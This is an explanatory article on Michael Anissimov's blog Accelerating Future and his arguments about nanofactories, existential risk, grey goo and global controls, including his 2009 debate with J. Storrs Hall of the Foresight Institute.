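# Accelerating Future on existential risk, molecular nanotechnology and other emerging technologies

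## What was Accelerating Future, and where did its ideas about nanotechnology come from?

Accelerating Future was a blog about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and about the dangers those technologies might bring. Michael Anissimov, a science and technology writer, started it in 2006 and posted most actively until around 2010. One of his recurring subjects was molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building large products with machines that position molecules one by one. Nobody had built such machines when he wrote, but he thought they could threaten human survival. He took the technical idea from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, and much of his worry about it from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a small volunteer group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN).

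Anissimov also worked for several of the organisations that spread these ideas. In the podcast *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, host Socrates (2010) introduced him as media director of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI. He was also North American fundraising director of the Lifeboat Foundation, which addresses catastrophic technological risks, and had consulted for CRN. A biographical note at World Transformed credits him with helping to conceive the Singularity Summit, a conference on transhumanist technologies, in 2005, when he was 21. According to the Alignment Forum wiki, he co-organised the event from 2009 to 2012.

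The blog had a real audience, though its size is uncertain. Socrates reported more than six million visits by June 2010, and the World Transformed note puts the readership at over 100,000 unique visitors a month, but such notes usually rely on information from their subject. Other bloggers provide better evidence that people read him attentively. Wood (2008), in *Accelerating Future*, a short post that shares the blog's name, recommended it for its well-written articles and picked out three. One was a step-by-step reply to Richard Jones, who had written a sceptical article about molecular nanotechnology for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Another gently criticised the more careless enthusiasts of the Singularity, the expected moment when smarter-than-human intelligence begins to improve itself.

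### The surviving texts

Anissimov's writing on technology comes in several forms, and confusing them can easily lead to misdating a claim. The oldest pieces are essays on his personal site. *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology* (Anissimov, 2004) predates the blog by two years and survives as a copy on Lifeboat's server.

The blog posts are less well preserved. LessWrong's wiki entry *Michael Anissimov* records the blog's address, but the posts that matter most for nanofactories survive largely as passages that other people quoted. Many of these quotations come from the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded in 1986 to study the consequences of advanced nanotechnology. It replied to Anissimov in *Self-replicating nanofactories?* (2009), *The first nanofactories* and *replicating nanofactories redux*, quoting a few of his sentences each time, so what remains of his side of the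 exchange is what an opponent chose to answer.

Anissimov also wrote reports for the Lifeboat Foundation. *First-Stage Nanoproducts and Nanoweaponry* is undated but treats 2010 as still in the future. *Top Ten Transhumanist Technologies* also circulated under other names. A post on another blog, *Anissimov: Top 10 Transhumanist Technologies* (2007), copied its ten headings on 12 July of that year. A month later the economics site Econlib (2007) quoted the entries on cryonics and virtual reality and credited them to the Lifeboat Foundation. Wood's third recommendation, an "older, introductory piece" listing promising technologies, is probably the same text.

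Lifeboat also had its own blog. Its posts on nanotechnology contain arguments similar to Anissimov's and link to his site, but they are not posts from Accelerating Future.

### Existential risk

These writings share the term "existential risk", which is Bostrom's. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). An existential risk is both global and terminal, unlike thinning of the ozone layer, which is global but endurable, or genocide, which is terminal but local. Its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole would recover from it.

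The definition matters in practice because, Bostrom argued, people cannot learn to handle existential risks by trial and error. They have learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them, working out what went wrong and doing better the next time. After an existential catastrophe there would be no next time, so somebody has to foresee the danger and pay for prevention beforehand. Bostrom expected that too little of this would happen, partly because reducing existential risk benefits everybody, whoever pays for it, and markets tend to undersupply such goods.

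Bostrom also held that a risk exists whenever people cannot rule out the bad outcome with what they know at the time. Some of the physicists behind the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later showed that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the first detonation as an existential risk, given the knowledge of the day. By this standard, a machine that nobody has built can qualify, even though Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether molecular manufacturing is feasible. But the standard also admits almost any imaginable device, so the case for including one depends heavily on how well somebody can explain how it would lead to disaster.

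Bostrom did explain how nanotechnology could lead to human extinction. He put its deliberate misuse first in a rough ranking of ways humanity might suddenly die out, though he meant the order as a basis for discussion. To him, a destructive self-copying robot seemed easier to design than a defence against it. He thought governments would struggle to police its makers, who would need no rare isotopes or large, visible plant. He also argued that two rival states with the technology would each have reason to arm without limit and to strike first in a crisis.

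### From the assembler to the nanofactory

Drexler began developing his proposal in the mid-1970s as an undergraduate at MIT. He published it in a journal article in 1981 and brought it to the public in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. In the book's opening pages, he observes that the same atoms can make up soil or ripe strawberries, depending on their arrangement. Technology consists of arranging atoms, and in his view people still do it crudely. A later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, retains these pages.

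Ordinary chemistry mixes substances in bulk and relies on molecules to collide in the right way. Drexler imagined the assembler, a programmable machine of molecular size that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that the assembler would supply the energy for the reaction through physical force, a process called mechanosynthesis. Repeating this step under program control would build a structure molecule by molecule. Drexler made large claims for assemblers but wrote that they would not be able to build everything that could exist, a limit that the popular phrase "universal assembler" tends to obscure.

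In his report on nanoweaponry, Anissimov described an assembler as basically an artificial ribosome, with perhaps a couple of million atoms. Ribosomes are the molecular machines in living cells that link amino acids into proteins according to genetic instructions. Their existence shows that programmable molecular machines are possible, but not whether a stiff, dry machine could do the same with diamond.

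A single assembler would place far too few atoms to make anything a person could pick up. Millions upon millions would have to work together, and the only plausible way to get so many was for assemblers to build copies of themselves. After forty doublings, one assembler would become more than a trillion. The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* recounts how Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, pictured a vat of assemblers growing a rocket engine from stored plans in less than a day, with almost no human attention.

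The self-copying also raised a fear nicknamed grey goo. If assemblers could live outside the vat and feed on whatever they found there, they might multiply until they had consumed the natural environment. Freitas and Merkle describe this as perhaps the earliest-recognised danger of molecular nanotechnology and the best known.

Drexler's second major book on the subject, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of a class he taught at Stanford. It is a textbook with equations and designs for molecular machines. In its new picture of production, the molecular tools sit in fixed positions inside a factory instead of floating about. They make small blocks, which larger machinery joins into bigger ones in stages until the product is finished. Chris Phoenix, one of CRN's two founders, worked out a version of this factory in 2003, and Freitas and Merkle trace its architecture back to *Nanosystems* and to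 related work by Drexler and Merkle.

This machine, the nanofactory, is what Anissimov usually had in mind. In his Lifeboat report, he quoted an estimate that a tabletop model of the Phoenix design might weigh 10 kg or less and produce 4 kg of diamondoid (stiff, diamond-like carbon material) in three hours. In a blog passage that survives in Futurismic's *How will the earliest nanofactories emerge?*, he wrote that a nanofactory would have more moving parts and more computers than a typical modern $100 million factory.

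This scheme still involves self-copying, since a nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, and the first ones would have to be made in roughly that way. *The Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Displays Gaps in Nanotechnology Understanding* (2007), a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, argues that going from one molecular manipulator to many trillions takes so many doublings that developers would never finish unless each took only hours. The post puts the number at about 33, but 33 doublings give fewer than nine billion. The correct number is more than forty, which strengthens the argument. Forty doublings would take 20 days at half a day each, but more than three years at a month each.

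### Why accidental grey goo became a lesser worry

Phoenix listed five abilities that true grey goo would need, and Anissimov repeated them in his 2004 essay: mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication. Bacteria have all five, but a tool fixed inside a nanofactory has only fabrication. It cannot travel, the factory's casing shelters it, its instructions come from a computer elsewhere, and somebody has to supply it with prepared feedstock. If it broke loose, it would have no feedstock and no way to look for any. To make grey goo, an engineer would have to add the other four abilities deliberately.

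A manufacturer would also have little reason to add them. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised a paper he had written with Phoenix, which argued that molecular manufacturing systems are simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. He complained that talk of runaway replicators had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition. Bostrom had already ranked accidental runaway replication well below deliberate misuse, because engineers could take precautions such as sealing the machines in or making them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. But the factory design does not remove his caveat that states under military pressure may choose risky designs anyway, as they did when they put nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

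As early as 2004, Anissimov called accidental grey goo on Earth unlikely. He was less sure about space, where self-copying machines sent to mine asteroids would have sunlight for power, carbon-rich rock for raw material, and no gravity or air friction to overcome. Even there, he expected lost minerals and annoying debris but little danger to human life. He worried more about what the owners of a working nanofactory might choose to make.

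Products sold in shops as "nanotechnology" have little to do with any of this. The New Atlantis article lists sunscreens, paints, stain-repellent clothing, anti-fogging glass and tennis equipment, all of which use very small particles or coatings for their unusual properties. These products come from materials science and contain no molecular machines. Drexler told *Wired News* that if research on waterproof fabric coatings counted as nanotechnology, the term had become almost meaningless.

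The shared name also misled people about the danger. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had warned of highly destructive insect-sized missiles. Lifeboat's 2007 post argued that such a missile could never do much damage, because chemical bonds hold only so much energy. The greater threat from molecular manufacturing, it said, would be the size, performance and quantity of the products. Tiny machinery can build large things, just as ribosomes have built organisms that weigh thousands of tons.

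### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Phoenix and Mike Treder, who had a background in business, founded CRN in December 2002. In its first press release, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (2003) described its role as mainly educational. Three months later, *CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers* (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003) listed 11 separate risks, invited criticism and warned that some of the group's opinions would probably change.

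CRN was more concerned about the consequences of cheap, rapid production than about grey goo. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix listed a fast-moving arms race leading to global war, severe economic and social disruption, oppressive government on a world scale, environmental damage and radically enhanced intelligences. The founders told Cascio (2006), in *Revolution in a Box*, that immense military power was their biggest worry, because a medium-sized nation that alone had the technology would be a superpower. The same capacity could build a surveillance system to track six billion people. The economic danger is that factories needing almost no labour, which would make goods cheap, would also remove the need for a great many workers.

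CRN's founders nevertheless wanted the technology developed as fast as safety allowed, "not because we believe it is safe, but because we believe it is risky". They reasoned that somebody would eventually build it, and that the realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development. They therefore rejected the strict form of the precautionary principle, which forbids risky action without counting the risks of inaction, and accepted a form that calls for the least risky plan that people could carry out.

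*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed relatively large, self-contained nanofactories that would be centrally controlled and able to make only approved designs. Households could then own one and make cheap goods without being able to make weapons.

This is hard to reconcile with CRN's other fears, because whoever approves the designs holds much of the power that the group did not want any one nation or corporation to have. The founders seem to have recognised this problem. In the 2006 interview they said that a worldwide ban on private nanofactories would probably be impossible and certainly oppressive, and they defended open-source design because it could produce new defences as well as new weapons. Restricting what a machine can make is milder than forbidding people to own it, but open-source designers would still need permission to build anything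 new.

Anissimov wrote his 2004 essay as an addition to CRN's list of dangers and told readers to study that list first. The dangers he added ranged from "green goo", living organisms enhanced by nanomachines until they spread out of control, to volcanic problems caused by careless burrowing. He also complained that CRN's website largely ignored superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. By April 2009 he had moved further away from CRN. In a blog passage that Foresight quoted that month, he named CRN, Foresight and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those whose position he found "remarkable". Foresight took him to mean that they were too calm about the prospect of a world of self-copying machines.

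## How dangerous did Anissimov think nanofactories would be, and what controls did he want?

In his Lifeboat report on nanoweaponry, Anissimov wrote that nanofactories would be the most dangerous technology humanity had ever faced, "thousands of times more dangerous than nuclear weapons". The report is undated, but it cites Michael Vassar's *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), so at least part of it probably dates from 2006 or later.

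This judgement rests on the claims that nanofactories could copy themselves so fast that a country would go from one to hundreds of millions within weeks, and that anybody who owned an unrestricted one could make weapons in enormous numbers. Lifeboat's unsigned 2007 blog post makes much the same argument. Anissimov's 2004 essay adds several kinds of harm that could happen without a war.

### From one nanofactory to 200 million

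Anissimov asked readers to imagine that somebody completes a 10 kg nanofactory on 1 January 2020 and that it takes 15 hours to copy itself. If every copy does the same, there will be more than 200 million machines, enough for most households in a large country, after 28 doublings, or 17.5 days. Anissimov rounded this up to 18 days, added a week for distribution and concluded that most homes could have a nanofactory within a month of its invention. He noted that the internet had taken about 15 years to reach half of American households.

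At 4 kg of goods every three hours, one machine would make nearly 12 tonnes a year, and 200 million would make about 2.3 billion tonnes. The arithmetic is correct, but the totals require every machine to run day and night at full speed.

The figures are based on a design by CRN's Chris Phoenix. Nobody had designed its central molecular tool in detail, so Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, took a rough production time from an earlier assembler proposal and called the resulting three-hour cycle "plausible, though not defensible". He then estimated that a factory could copy itself in three or four such cycles. Freitas and Merkle give twelve hours for the same design, where Anissimov has fifteen. The difference hardly matters, since 28 doublings at twelve hours each would take 14 days, but a duplication time of a week would stretch the process to over six months.

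*the industrial explosion*, a later essay about automated manufacturing, gives a general reason to expect tiny machinery to copy itself quickly. Bacteria reproduce faster than large organisms, and a small object has more surface for its volume through which to absorb material. But a blogger called selenite0, who published calculations on Phoenix's paper, thought Phoenix's factory would need a lot of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself as fast as the paper described.

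Anissimov acknowledged that early nanofactories would probably need a great deal of power and feedstock, which would delay the explosion. He still kept the example because he thought nobody would mass-produce a nanofactory until it used fairly little power and could accept imperfect feedstock.

Going by Phoenix's numbers, power seems a larger obstacle than this implies. One of his factories would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat at full speed, so 200 million would need some 40 trillion watts. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, put all human energy use in 1998 at 12 trillion watts. Building the machines would also strain the supply. Phoenix calculated that a large, one-gigawatt power plant could support the production of about 12,000 nanofactories a day, not counting the energy needed to make feedstock. At that rate, 200 million would take the full output of more than 900 such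 plants for 18 days. Demand would be very uneven, though, because half of the machines would be built in the last 15 hours.

The factories could make their own solar collectors, which Phoenix expected to generate as much energy within days as had been used to make them. But on his figure of four square miles per gigawatt, running all 200 million factories at full speed would take about 160,000 square miles of collectors, roughly the area of California. The Foresight Institute's *more energy* describes the general problem that people could build far more machinery than they could power, since a motor of about a megawatt might occupy one cubic millimetre.

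Distribution within a week also depends on the makers wanting to give the machines away or sell them cheaply. Anissimov acknowledged that adoption might take months or years if they kept the price high. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, thought it unreasonable to expect established businesses to fund such a product and then allow its unrestricted sale, when it would have no economic value to manufacturers.

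The 2007 Lifeboat Foundation post includes a second growth calculation, in which a 100 kg nanofactory that doubles every 12 hours becomes 819,200 kg of nanofactory in a week. That figure is the result of 13 doublings, but a week has room for 14, which would give 1,638,400 kg. The half-day error changes nothing important.

The post's claim that developers could never finish a much slower machine is weaker. Phoenix's plan for growing a nanofactory from a single assembler has about 60 steps. At a week per step, the plan would take about 14 months, which is not long for a major engineering project. After a week, the resulting factory would have made one copy of itself instead of thousands. It could still multiply to 200 million in about six and a half months, given enough power, but governments would have much longer to notice and respond.

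### What the owners might make

CRN's other founder, Mike Treder, summed up the danger in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, saying, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." The 2007 post takes the same view, which is why its author was so irritated by the insect-sized missiles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The post compares such a missile to a meal in a pill, because better manufacturing can make computers much faster but can't increase the energy in an explosive by a comparable amount.

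The objection is sound, but it addresses only half of the *Bulletin*'s sentence. The other half warned of microscopic systems for delivering pathogens, and the energy limit gives no protection against these because a pathogen does its harm by multiplying in the victim. The post expected "microscopic killing machines" to become a risk, though a lesser one. It also portrayed the *Bulletin* as poorly informed, but only a month earlier the magazine had published *The stealth threat* (2007), an interview with Drexler about a possible arms race and how to prevent misuse of the technology.

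The larger danger, according to the post, was that an unscrupulous government could mass-produce missiles, helicopters and tanks better than anybody else's. Anissimov went further in his report, listing guns and armour, swarms of drones, advanced aircraft, beam weapons, millions of missiles and equipment for enriching uranium. He thought somebody with an unrestricted nanofactory could have them after a couple of months of manufacturing and "a few million dollars worth of programming and engineering".

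That budget is one of the least convincing numbers in the report. A nanofactory would make extra copies of a weapon very cheap, but someone would still have to design the first one and make it work, and a modern combat aircraft typically costs billions of dollars to develop. The argument in the 2007 post is more careful because it makes the threat depend on whether a government's engineers can redesign their weapons in diamondoid.

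Anissimov also exaggerated what the material could do. Phoenix expected diamond's strength to make products at least ten times lighter than conventional ones. Anissimov suggested that a car like the 2,000 kg Mercedes S-class might weigh about a hundredth of an ounce without its fuel, which is about seven million times lighter. His general argument does not need this larger claim, because a tenfold saving would already be valuable in a missile or an aircraft. But the claim makes his more detailed weapon specifications hard to trust. Kosal's later study of international security, *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, found that the predicted new class of weapons "remains to be realized".

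Anissimov argued that even a 1% chance of extinction would be intolerable, because the future might contain trillions of worthwhile lives. By that reasoning, a 1% risk to a trillion future people is as bad as the certain loss of ten billion. He offered the 1% as an illustration and did not estimate the real probability. His scenarios explain how one country could use such weapons to devastate another, which would be horrifying but not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense. To show how this could lead to extinction, he needed something like Bostrom's unlimited arms race, but the report mentions arms races only in passing. He still told people who hoped to live for centuries that reducing these risks would add more to their expected lifespan than anything else they could do.

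### Harm without a war

The 2004 essay describes side effects that might follow even if nobody built a weapon, including the use of forests as raw material. Anissimov pointed out that wood is rich in carbon and energy, so a nation too impatient to build solar panels or reactors might be tempted to feed its trees to nanofactories. It would need enormous harvesting machines and would at first have to purify the material, though later factories might do that themselves. He seems to have thought this use of forests almost inevitable. In the Lifeboat report, however, he wrote that carbon was extremely cheap and could be mined almost anywhere, which leaves energy as the main reason to cut down a forest.

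Anissimov also thought that grey goo would be easier to make by accident in space than on Earth. The machines would need better shielding there against cosmic rays, as well as rudimentary AI and some ability to act as a swarm. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which Anissimov cited, held that machines able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build and were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. The two views are compatible because an asteroid-mining company would have a commercial reason to give its machines many of the dangerous abilities on purpose, and the accident would be losing control of them.

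The most carefully quantified item in the essay is a limit on waste heat. All working machines give off heat, and enough of them would warm the planet directly, regardless of greenhouse gases. Anissimov took his figures from an essay by Robert Bradbury, and Freitas had explained the reasoning behind the same figures in 1999. The Earth receives about 175,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Climatologists had speculated that the polar ice caps might melt if human activity released about 1% of that, so Freitas took a thousand trillion watts (10^15) as a "fairly liberal estimate" of the maximum.

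This allows 100,000 watts for each of ten billion people. (The surviving copy of Anissimov's essay has "105 W", a misprint for 10^5.) A nanorobot one thousandth of a millimetre across might use ten trillionths of a watt, so each person could have ten thousand trillion of them working continuously, weighing about 10 kg in total. Idle machines would not count. Freitas added that people might insist on a much lower limit, close to the energy use of the 1990s, which would cut the allowance to about 100 grams each.

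One of Phoenix's nanofactories running at full speed would use twice a person's allowance. The 200 million machines in Anissimov's example would produce only 4% of the maximum heat, but five billion would reach it. The limit is less strict for solar power collected on the ground, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. It applies most clearly to nuclear energy and to sunlight brought down from space. Anissimov concluded that people could easily cross the threshold unless there were global restrictions on building nanomachines. A global rule makes sense, because each owner would gain from running more machines while the whole world shared the heat.

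### A central authority

To limit weapons, Anissimov wanted controls on what a nanofactory could make. The safest option, he wrote, was for a central authority to approve every product design. The authority would have to judge which designs were safe, protect the factories from tampering and enforce the law against people who tried to evade it. He knew many of his readers would hate this. He told supporters of open-source software and file sharing that freely available weapon designs would cause unprecedented trouble, and told libertarians to give up their dream of minimal government. The rules would have to be global, with no exemptions for rogue states, because a single rogue state could make enough weapons to destroy any opponent's capital.

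The Lifeboat Foundation post proposes milder controls, with limits on the type, quantity and quality of products, and permits and inspections like those for industrial machinery. It suggests that existing regulators could handle some of the work.

Anissimov's plan resembles CRN's proposal for factories that make only approved designs, and it raises the same problem of who would control the approvers. Also, if an unrestricted nanofactory could be in most homes within a month, governments would have to create the authority before anyone finished the invention. Anissimov expected senior officials to act once they understood the technology's potential. But his report also quotes the writer Ed Regis on Drexler's belief that the first nation to develop it would become the world's dominant power. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to keep the technology for itself.

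Anissimov acknowledged that restricting nanofactories would have "a horrible negative effect" on people without decent housing, electricity or clean water, who had the most to gain from goods that cost little more than their raw materials. The size of that effect would depend on the kind of restriction. A ban on owning nanofactories would take away nearly all of the benefit, whereas a system of approved designs could let people make houses and water pumps but not missiles, provided that the authority approving them worked quickly and did not favour the rich.

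Anissimov would have preferred to hold the technology back until people could manage it with minimal risk. He did not think this was possible once international research had begun and investors were paying for it, "which has already happened for nano". But most of that money was for new materials and coatings, which do not lead directly to nanofactories. A reader commenting on Lifeboat's post in 2007 complained that there was very little research into molecular manufacturing, though a defender of the post replied that dozens of labs were working on it. If the reader was right, delay was more practical than Anissimov believed, at least for a while. He also considered a gradual release, or deliberately weak early models, but doubted that either would last against competition from other companies and governments.

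He had been even more pessimistic in a 2004 essay. He thought restrictions on nanofactories would probably not last long against people with enhanced intelligence, and he concluded that only a benevolent superintelligence could manage the dangers. The later report does not explain why a human authority would do better.

### Freitas's alternative

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, considered a more drastic remedy than Anissimov's, which was for governments to ban research into the technology. In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) argued that a ban would make the world less safe. It would fail, because no government could stop every group for ever. It would also slow responsible groups more than reckless ones, delaying the defences that people would need when somebody broke the ban.

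As evidence he quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who argued that German missiles later hit London "rather than the other way around" because a British law of 1875 had banned private experiments with explosives and rockets. This proves little, since almost seventy years and two world wars separate the law from the missiles. The argument about defences is stronger and does not depend on this example.

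Freitas preferred to regulate each product according to its danger, as governments already do with fireworks. Anybody can buy a highway flare, only licensed professionals can use large skyrockets, and treaties limit nuclear explosives to a few states. He would ban any self-copying machine that could forage in the environment, which would presumably include Anissimov's asteroid miners. Other self-copying machines could be made safe by design, for example by making them depend on instructions broadcast from outside and on an ingredient they could neither make nor find. He noted that humanity already lives with many things that copy themselves, including yeast in brewing and the engineered bacteria that have made insulin since 1982.

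These safeguards deal with grey goo much better than with Anissimov's main worry, because a nanofactory that can never escape or evolve can still make missiles for its owner. Freitas himself quoted a paper in which Phoenix and Drexler said that weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment, so people should treat the danger as a matter of arms control.

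Freitas and Anissimov disagreed about how much cheating on arms control the world could survive. Freitas assumed that some criminals and rogue states would break the rules, as they do with drugs and chemical weapons, and he relied on monitoring and on defences prepared in advance. In his comparison with nuclear weapons, he even accepted that a few states would keep the most dangerous products. Anissimov thought that even one uncontrolled state was too many. If attackers have a large advantage over defenders, as Bostrom feared, Anissimov's stricter rule is easier to justify but also harder to enforce without giving the authority overwhelming weapons of its own.

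Firefighters and drug inspectors usually have time to respond before a local failure becomes a national one, but a smuggler with one unrestricted nanofactory would have about 2,000 after a week, given Anissimov's 15-hour duplication time. At full speed, those machines would draw some 400 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station supplies, which would be difficult to hide. The smuggler could run them more slowly to avoid attention, but they would then multiply more slowly, giving inspectors longer to find them.

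## Would nanofactories arrive as suddenly as the blog feared?

In making his case for strict global controls, Anissimov assumed that nanofactories would spread within weeks of their invention. In 2009 he argued about this with J. Storrs Hall, who wrote for the Foresight Institute and had published *Nanofuture*, a book on the technology. Hall expected early nanofactories to be feeble, expensive machines that would take decades to improve.

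Hall first replied on the Foresight Institute's blog in April 2009. *The first nanofactories* and *Limited, expensive nanofactories* are undated, but they probably date from late May or June, because they appear in that order in the institute's archive, shortly after a post about the search engine Wolfram Alpha, which had just launched in May 2009. *replicating nanofactories redux* is harder to date, though its title suggests that it soon followed the first reply.

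### Yeast, elephants and the singleton

Hall began with Anissimov's remark about people who thought humanity could manage universal self-replicating constructors "without a near-certain likelihood of disaster". A universal constructor is a machine that can make almost anything, including a copy of itself. According to the Foresight Institute post, Anissimov then jumped to the conclusion that the world needed a "singleton", with little argument beyond the existence of terrorists. A singleton is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world that can prevent threats to its own rule. Anissimov apparently thought the singleton might have to be a self-improving AI.

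This paraphrase comes from an opponent, Hall, who described the singleton as a benevolent world dictatorship and was not trying to make the idea attractive. But it fits Anissimov's 2004 essay, which ended by calling for superintelligence to manage the dangers of nanotechnology.

Hall answered that people had been managing self-replicating constructors, from yeast to elephants, for tens of thousands of years. These can live in the wild, and breeders have redesigned some of them, slowly turning wolves into Pekingese. The comparison shows that something can copy itself and still be manageable. But it does little to answer Anissimov's main worry, because yeast can't be instructed to make weapons such as missiles. Living replicators also include smallpox and the 1918 influenza, which humanity survived with little control over them.

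Hall's argument about terrorists was better. He guessed that molecular manufacturing was still 20 years away even for the leading laboratories. He also argued that anybody skilled enough to misuse it could already be engineering a strain of swine flu, and asked why nobody was. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had in fact tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, despite having money and trained scientists, which supports Hall's view that the necessary skill is scarce. But a nanofactory that could make whatever its owner downloaded would reduce the need for skill, which is why Anissimov worried so much about freely available weapon designs.

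Hall also doubted that universal constructors would ever reach the public. One that worked at the molecular level would need a separate licence for every regulated substance it could make. It would also be a poor way to make ordinary goods. By his analysis, a universal constructor would take months to do what specialised machinery could do in milliseconds, so only researchers would want one.

That holds for shoes, but an army might want a machine because it can spread. In *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a member of Foresight describes a dinner at which Ray Kurzweil raised this point, just after his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* came out. Kurzweil suspected that Foresight had turned away from self-replicating assemblers largely for political reasons. He thought people would still need them as a defence against malevolent ones.

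Hall said that the world already had a singleton in the US government, which had shown it was willing to stop outsiders from acquiring even minor weapons of mass destruction. But North Korea had tested a nuclear device in 2006 and tested another in May 2009, within weeks of Hall's post. A singleton in Bostrom's sense would also have to be able to stop Russia and China. Hall was more convincing when he said that no new power would depose the United States without a struggle. If he was right, an attempt to create a singleton could start the kind of war its supporters hoped to prevent.

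Hall proposed using an AI to run each desktop fabricator, arguing that anybody able to build a machine that could rule the world could surely build one for this smaller job. The AI would help honest users make safe products and would consult a worldwide network of similar AIs and human experts. Hall therefore considered consumer nanofactories "really a non-problem" and thought that research laboratories could adopt and extend the safeguards already used in biotechnology. His supervised fabricator is closer to Anissimov's system of approved designs than he admitted, because somebody would still have to decide what the AI should refuse to make and stop owners from disabling it.

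### The charge of alarmism

Anissimov described Foresight's general attitude as "we'll figure these things out as we go". In *replicating nanofactories redux*, the Foresight Institute protested that it had studied such problems since its founding. Like CRN, it favoured prompt development by "a responsible mainstream". It argued that unjustified alarm about spectacular but poorly studied dangers would slow useful work and so condemn most of humanity to needless poverty, disease and death.

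The post compared nanotechnology to the printing press, which spread literacy and was followed by religious wars across Europe. It argued that even a ruler who foresaw the wars should not have suppressed printing and left the serfs illiterate. But Europe recovered from those wars, whereas Anissimov was writing about disasters that might leave no survivors. The analogy helps only if people could also recover from the harm molecular manufacturing might do.

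Foresight's other example was grey goo, which it called a legitimate concern until researchers worked out actual designs and turned from free-floating assemblers to nanofactories. This is good evidence for studying a technology in engineering detail, but weaker evidence against raising alarms early, because Drexler had publicised the danger of runaway assemblers before anyone had done that work.

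### An ENIAC or a microchip?

In a passage that the Foresight Institute quoted in *The first nanofactories*, Anissimov listed the probable weaknesses of the first nanofactories, including inflexible chemistry, electricity consumption and a limited range of designs. He still predicted that the first model might become one of the most widely distributed. He expected a "near-exponential flood" of nanofactories and their products unless self-copying was seriously restricted.

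Hall pictured a much less convenient early nanofactory. It might work with DNA and protein, diamondoid in a high vacuum, or perhaps tungsten carbide. It would build only in its own material, and skilled scientists would have to carefully guide it through thousands of steps. It would be very unlikely to copy itself before it broke down.

He wrote that owning one would be like owning ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946, when hardly anyone could get useful work out of it and nobody yet needed to worry about viruses and spam. Even an advanced nanofactory would at first be like a modern supercomputer delivered in 1946 with no software and only switches and panel lights to control it. This is a strong objection to Anissimov's claim that a few million dollars of programming and engineering would be enough to produce an arsenal.

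Anissimov replied that the difficulties would appear earlier, when researchers were working with single assemblers or small groups of them. By the time they had a nanofactory, they would have overcome the main technical obstacles. In a passage that Futurismic quoted, he argued that a nanofactory would have too many moving parts for anyone to manage individually, so it could not exist unless its basic operations were automatic.

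He was surely right that people could not steer trillions of tiny tools by hand. But someone would still have to design useful products for automatic tools to make, just as someone has to write the page that an office printer prints. Automation also does not guarantee that a machine will be cheap or reliable.

Futurismic took Anissimov's side and suggested comparing nanofactories with microchips, which have spread almost everywhere and which people use without knowing how they work. But the history of microchips fits Hall's view better. The first commercial ones, in the early 1960s, held only a few transistors and were so expensive that the US military and space programmes were their main customers. They took years to reach ordinary homes. However, neither a microchip nor an ENIAC can make a copy of itself, so both analogies leave out the ability that made Anissimov expect a flood.

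Hall expected the governments of the major powers to develop nanofactories fastest. They already had nuclear weapons and would have little reason to upset the existing order, and the technology would help them watch for anybody else who tried. He also thought fairly capable AI would exist by then and help people design products. Some of this AI would be in tiny defensive machines, ready for when "someone's nano-assassin floats over on the jet stream". But AI that sped up design work would also shorten the decades of slow improvement that his ENIAC comparison implied.

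### A month from replacing everything

Anissimov complained that Hall seemed to call any nanomachine that made another nanomachine a "nanofactory". Anissimov used the word only for an advanced, user-friendly desktop system, and he had seen CRN use it that way thousands of times. Hall replied in the Foresight Institute post *Limited, expensive nanofactories*. He agreed that this was the usual meaning but predicted that people would apply the word to almost any desktop manufacturing machine, as they had stretched "nanotechnology".

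Anissimov's definition of a nanofactory excludes all the feeble machines that Hall was describing, so the first machine to meet it would be powerful. Anissimov could be right that such a machine would spread quickly, and Hall could also be right that people would first spend decades with worse ones.

Hall thought that nanofactories would develop from 3D printers, which were getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and he saw no reason to expect a sudden jump. Billion-dollar plants would be making tabletop machines long before such a machine could copy itself, and the machines would become as common as laser printers. They would make "almost anything" except the programmable molecular equipment needed for more nanofactories, because specialised plants would make that faster and more cheaply. A household could therefore own one without being able to start exponential growth in their number.

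Hall did consider self-copying important. In an earlier conference paper, *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, he had called it a major requirement for the high productivity that people hoped to get from molecular manufacturing. He also argued that repeating the same design was a poor way to grow. He proposed instead that two first-generation factories should together build a second-generation one, twice as big and complex, with more specialised production lines. Because the new factory would work faster, it would take less time to build its successor.

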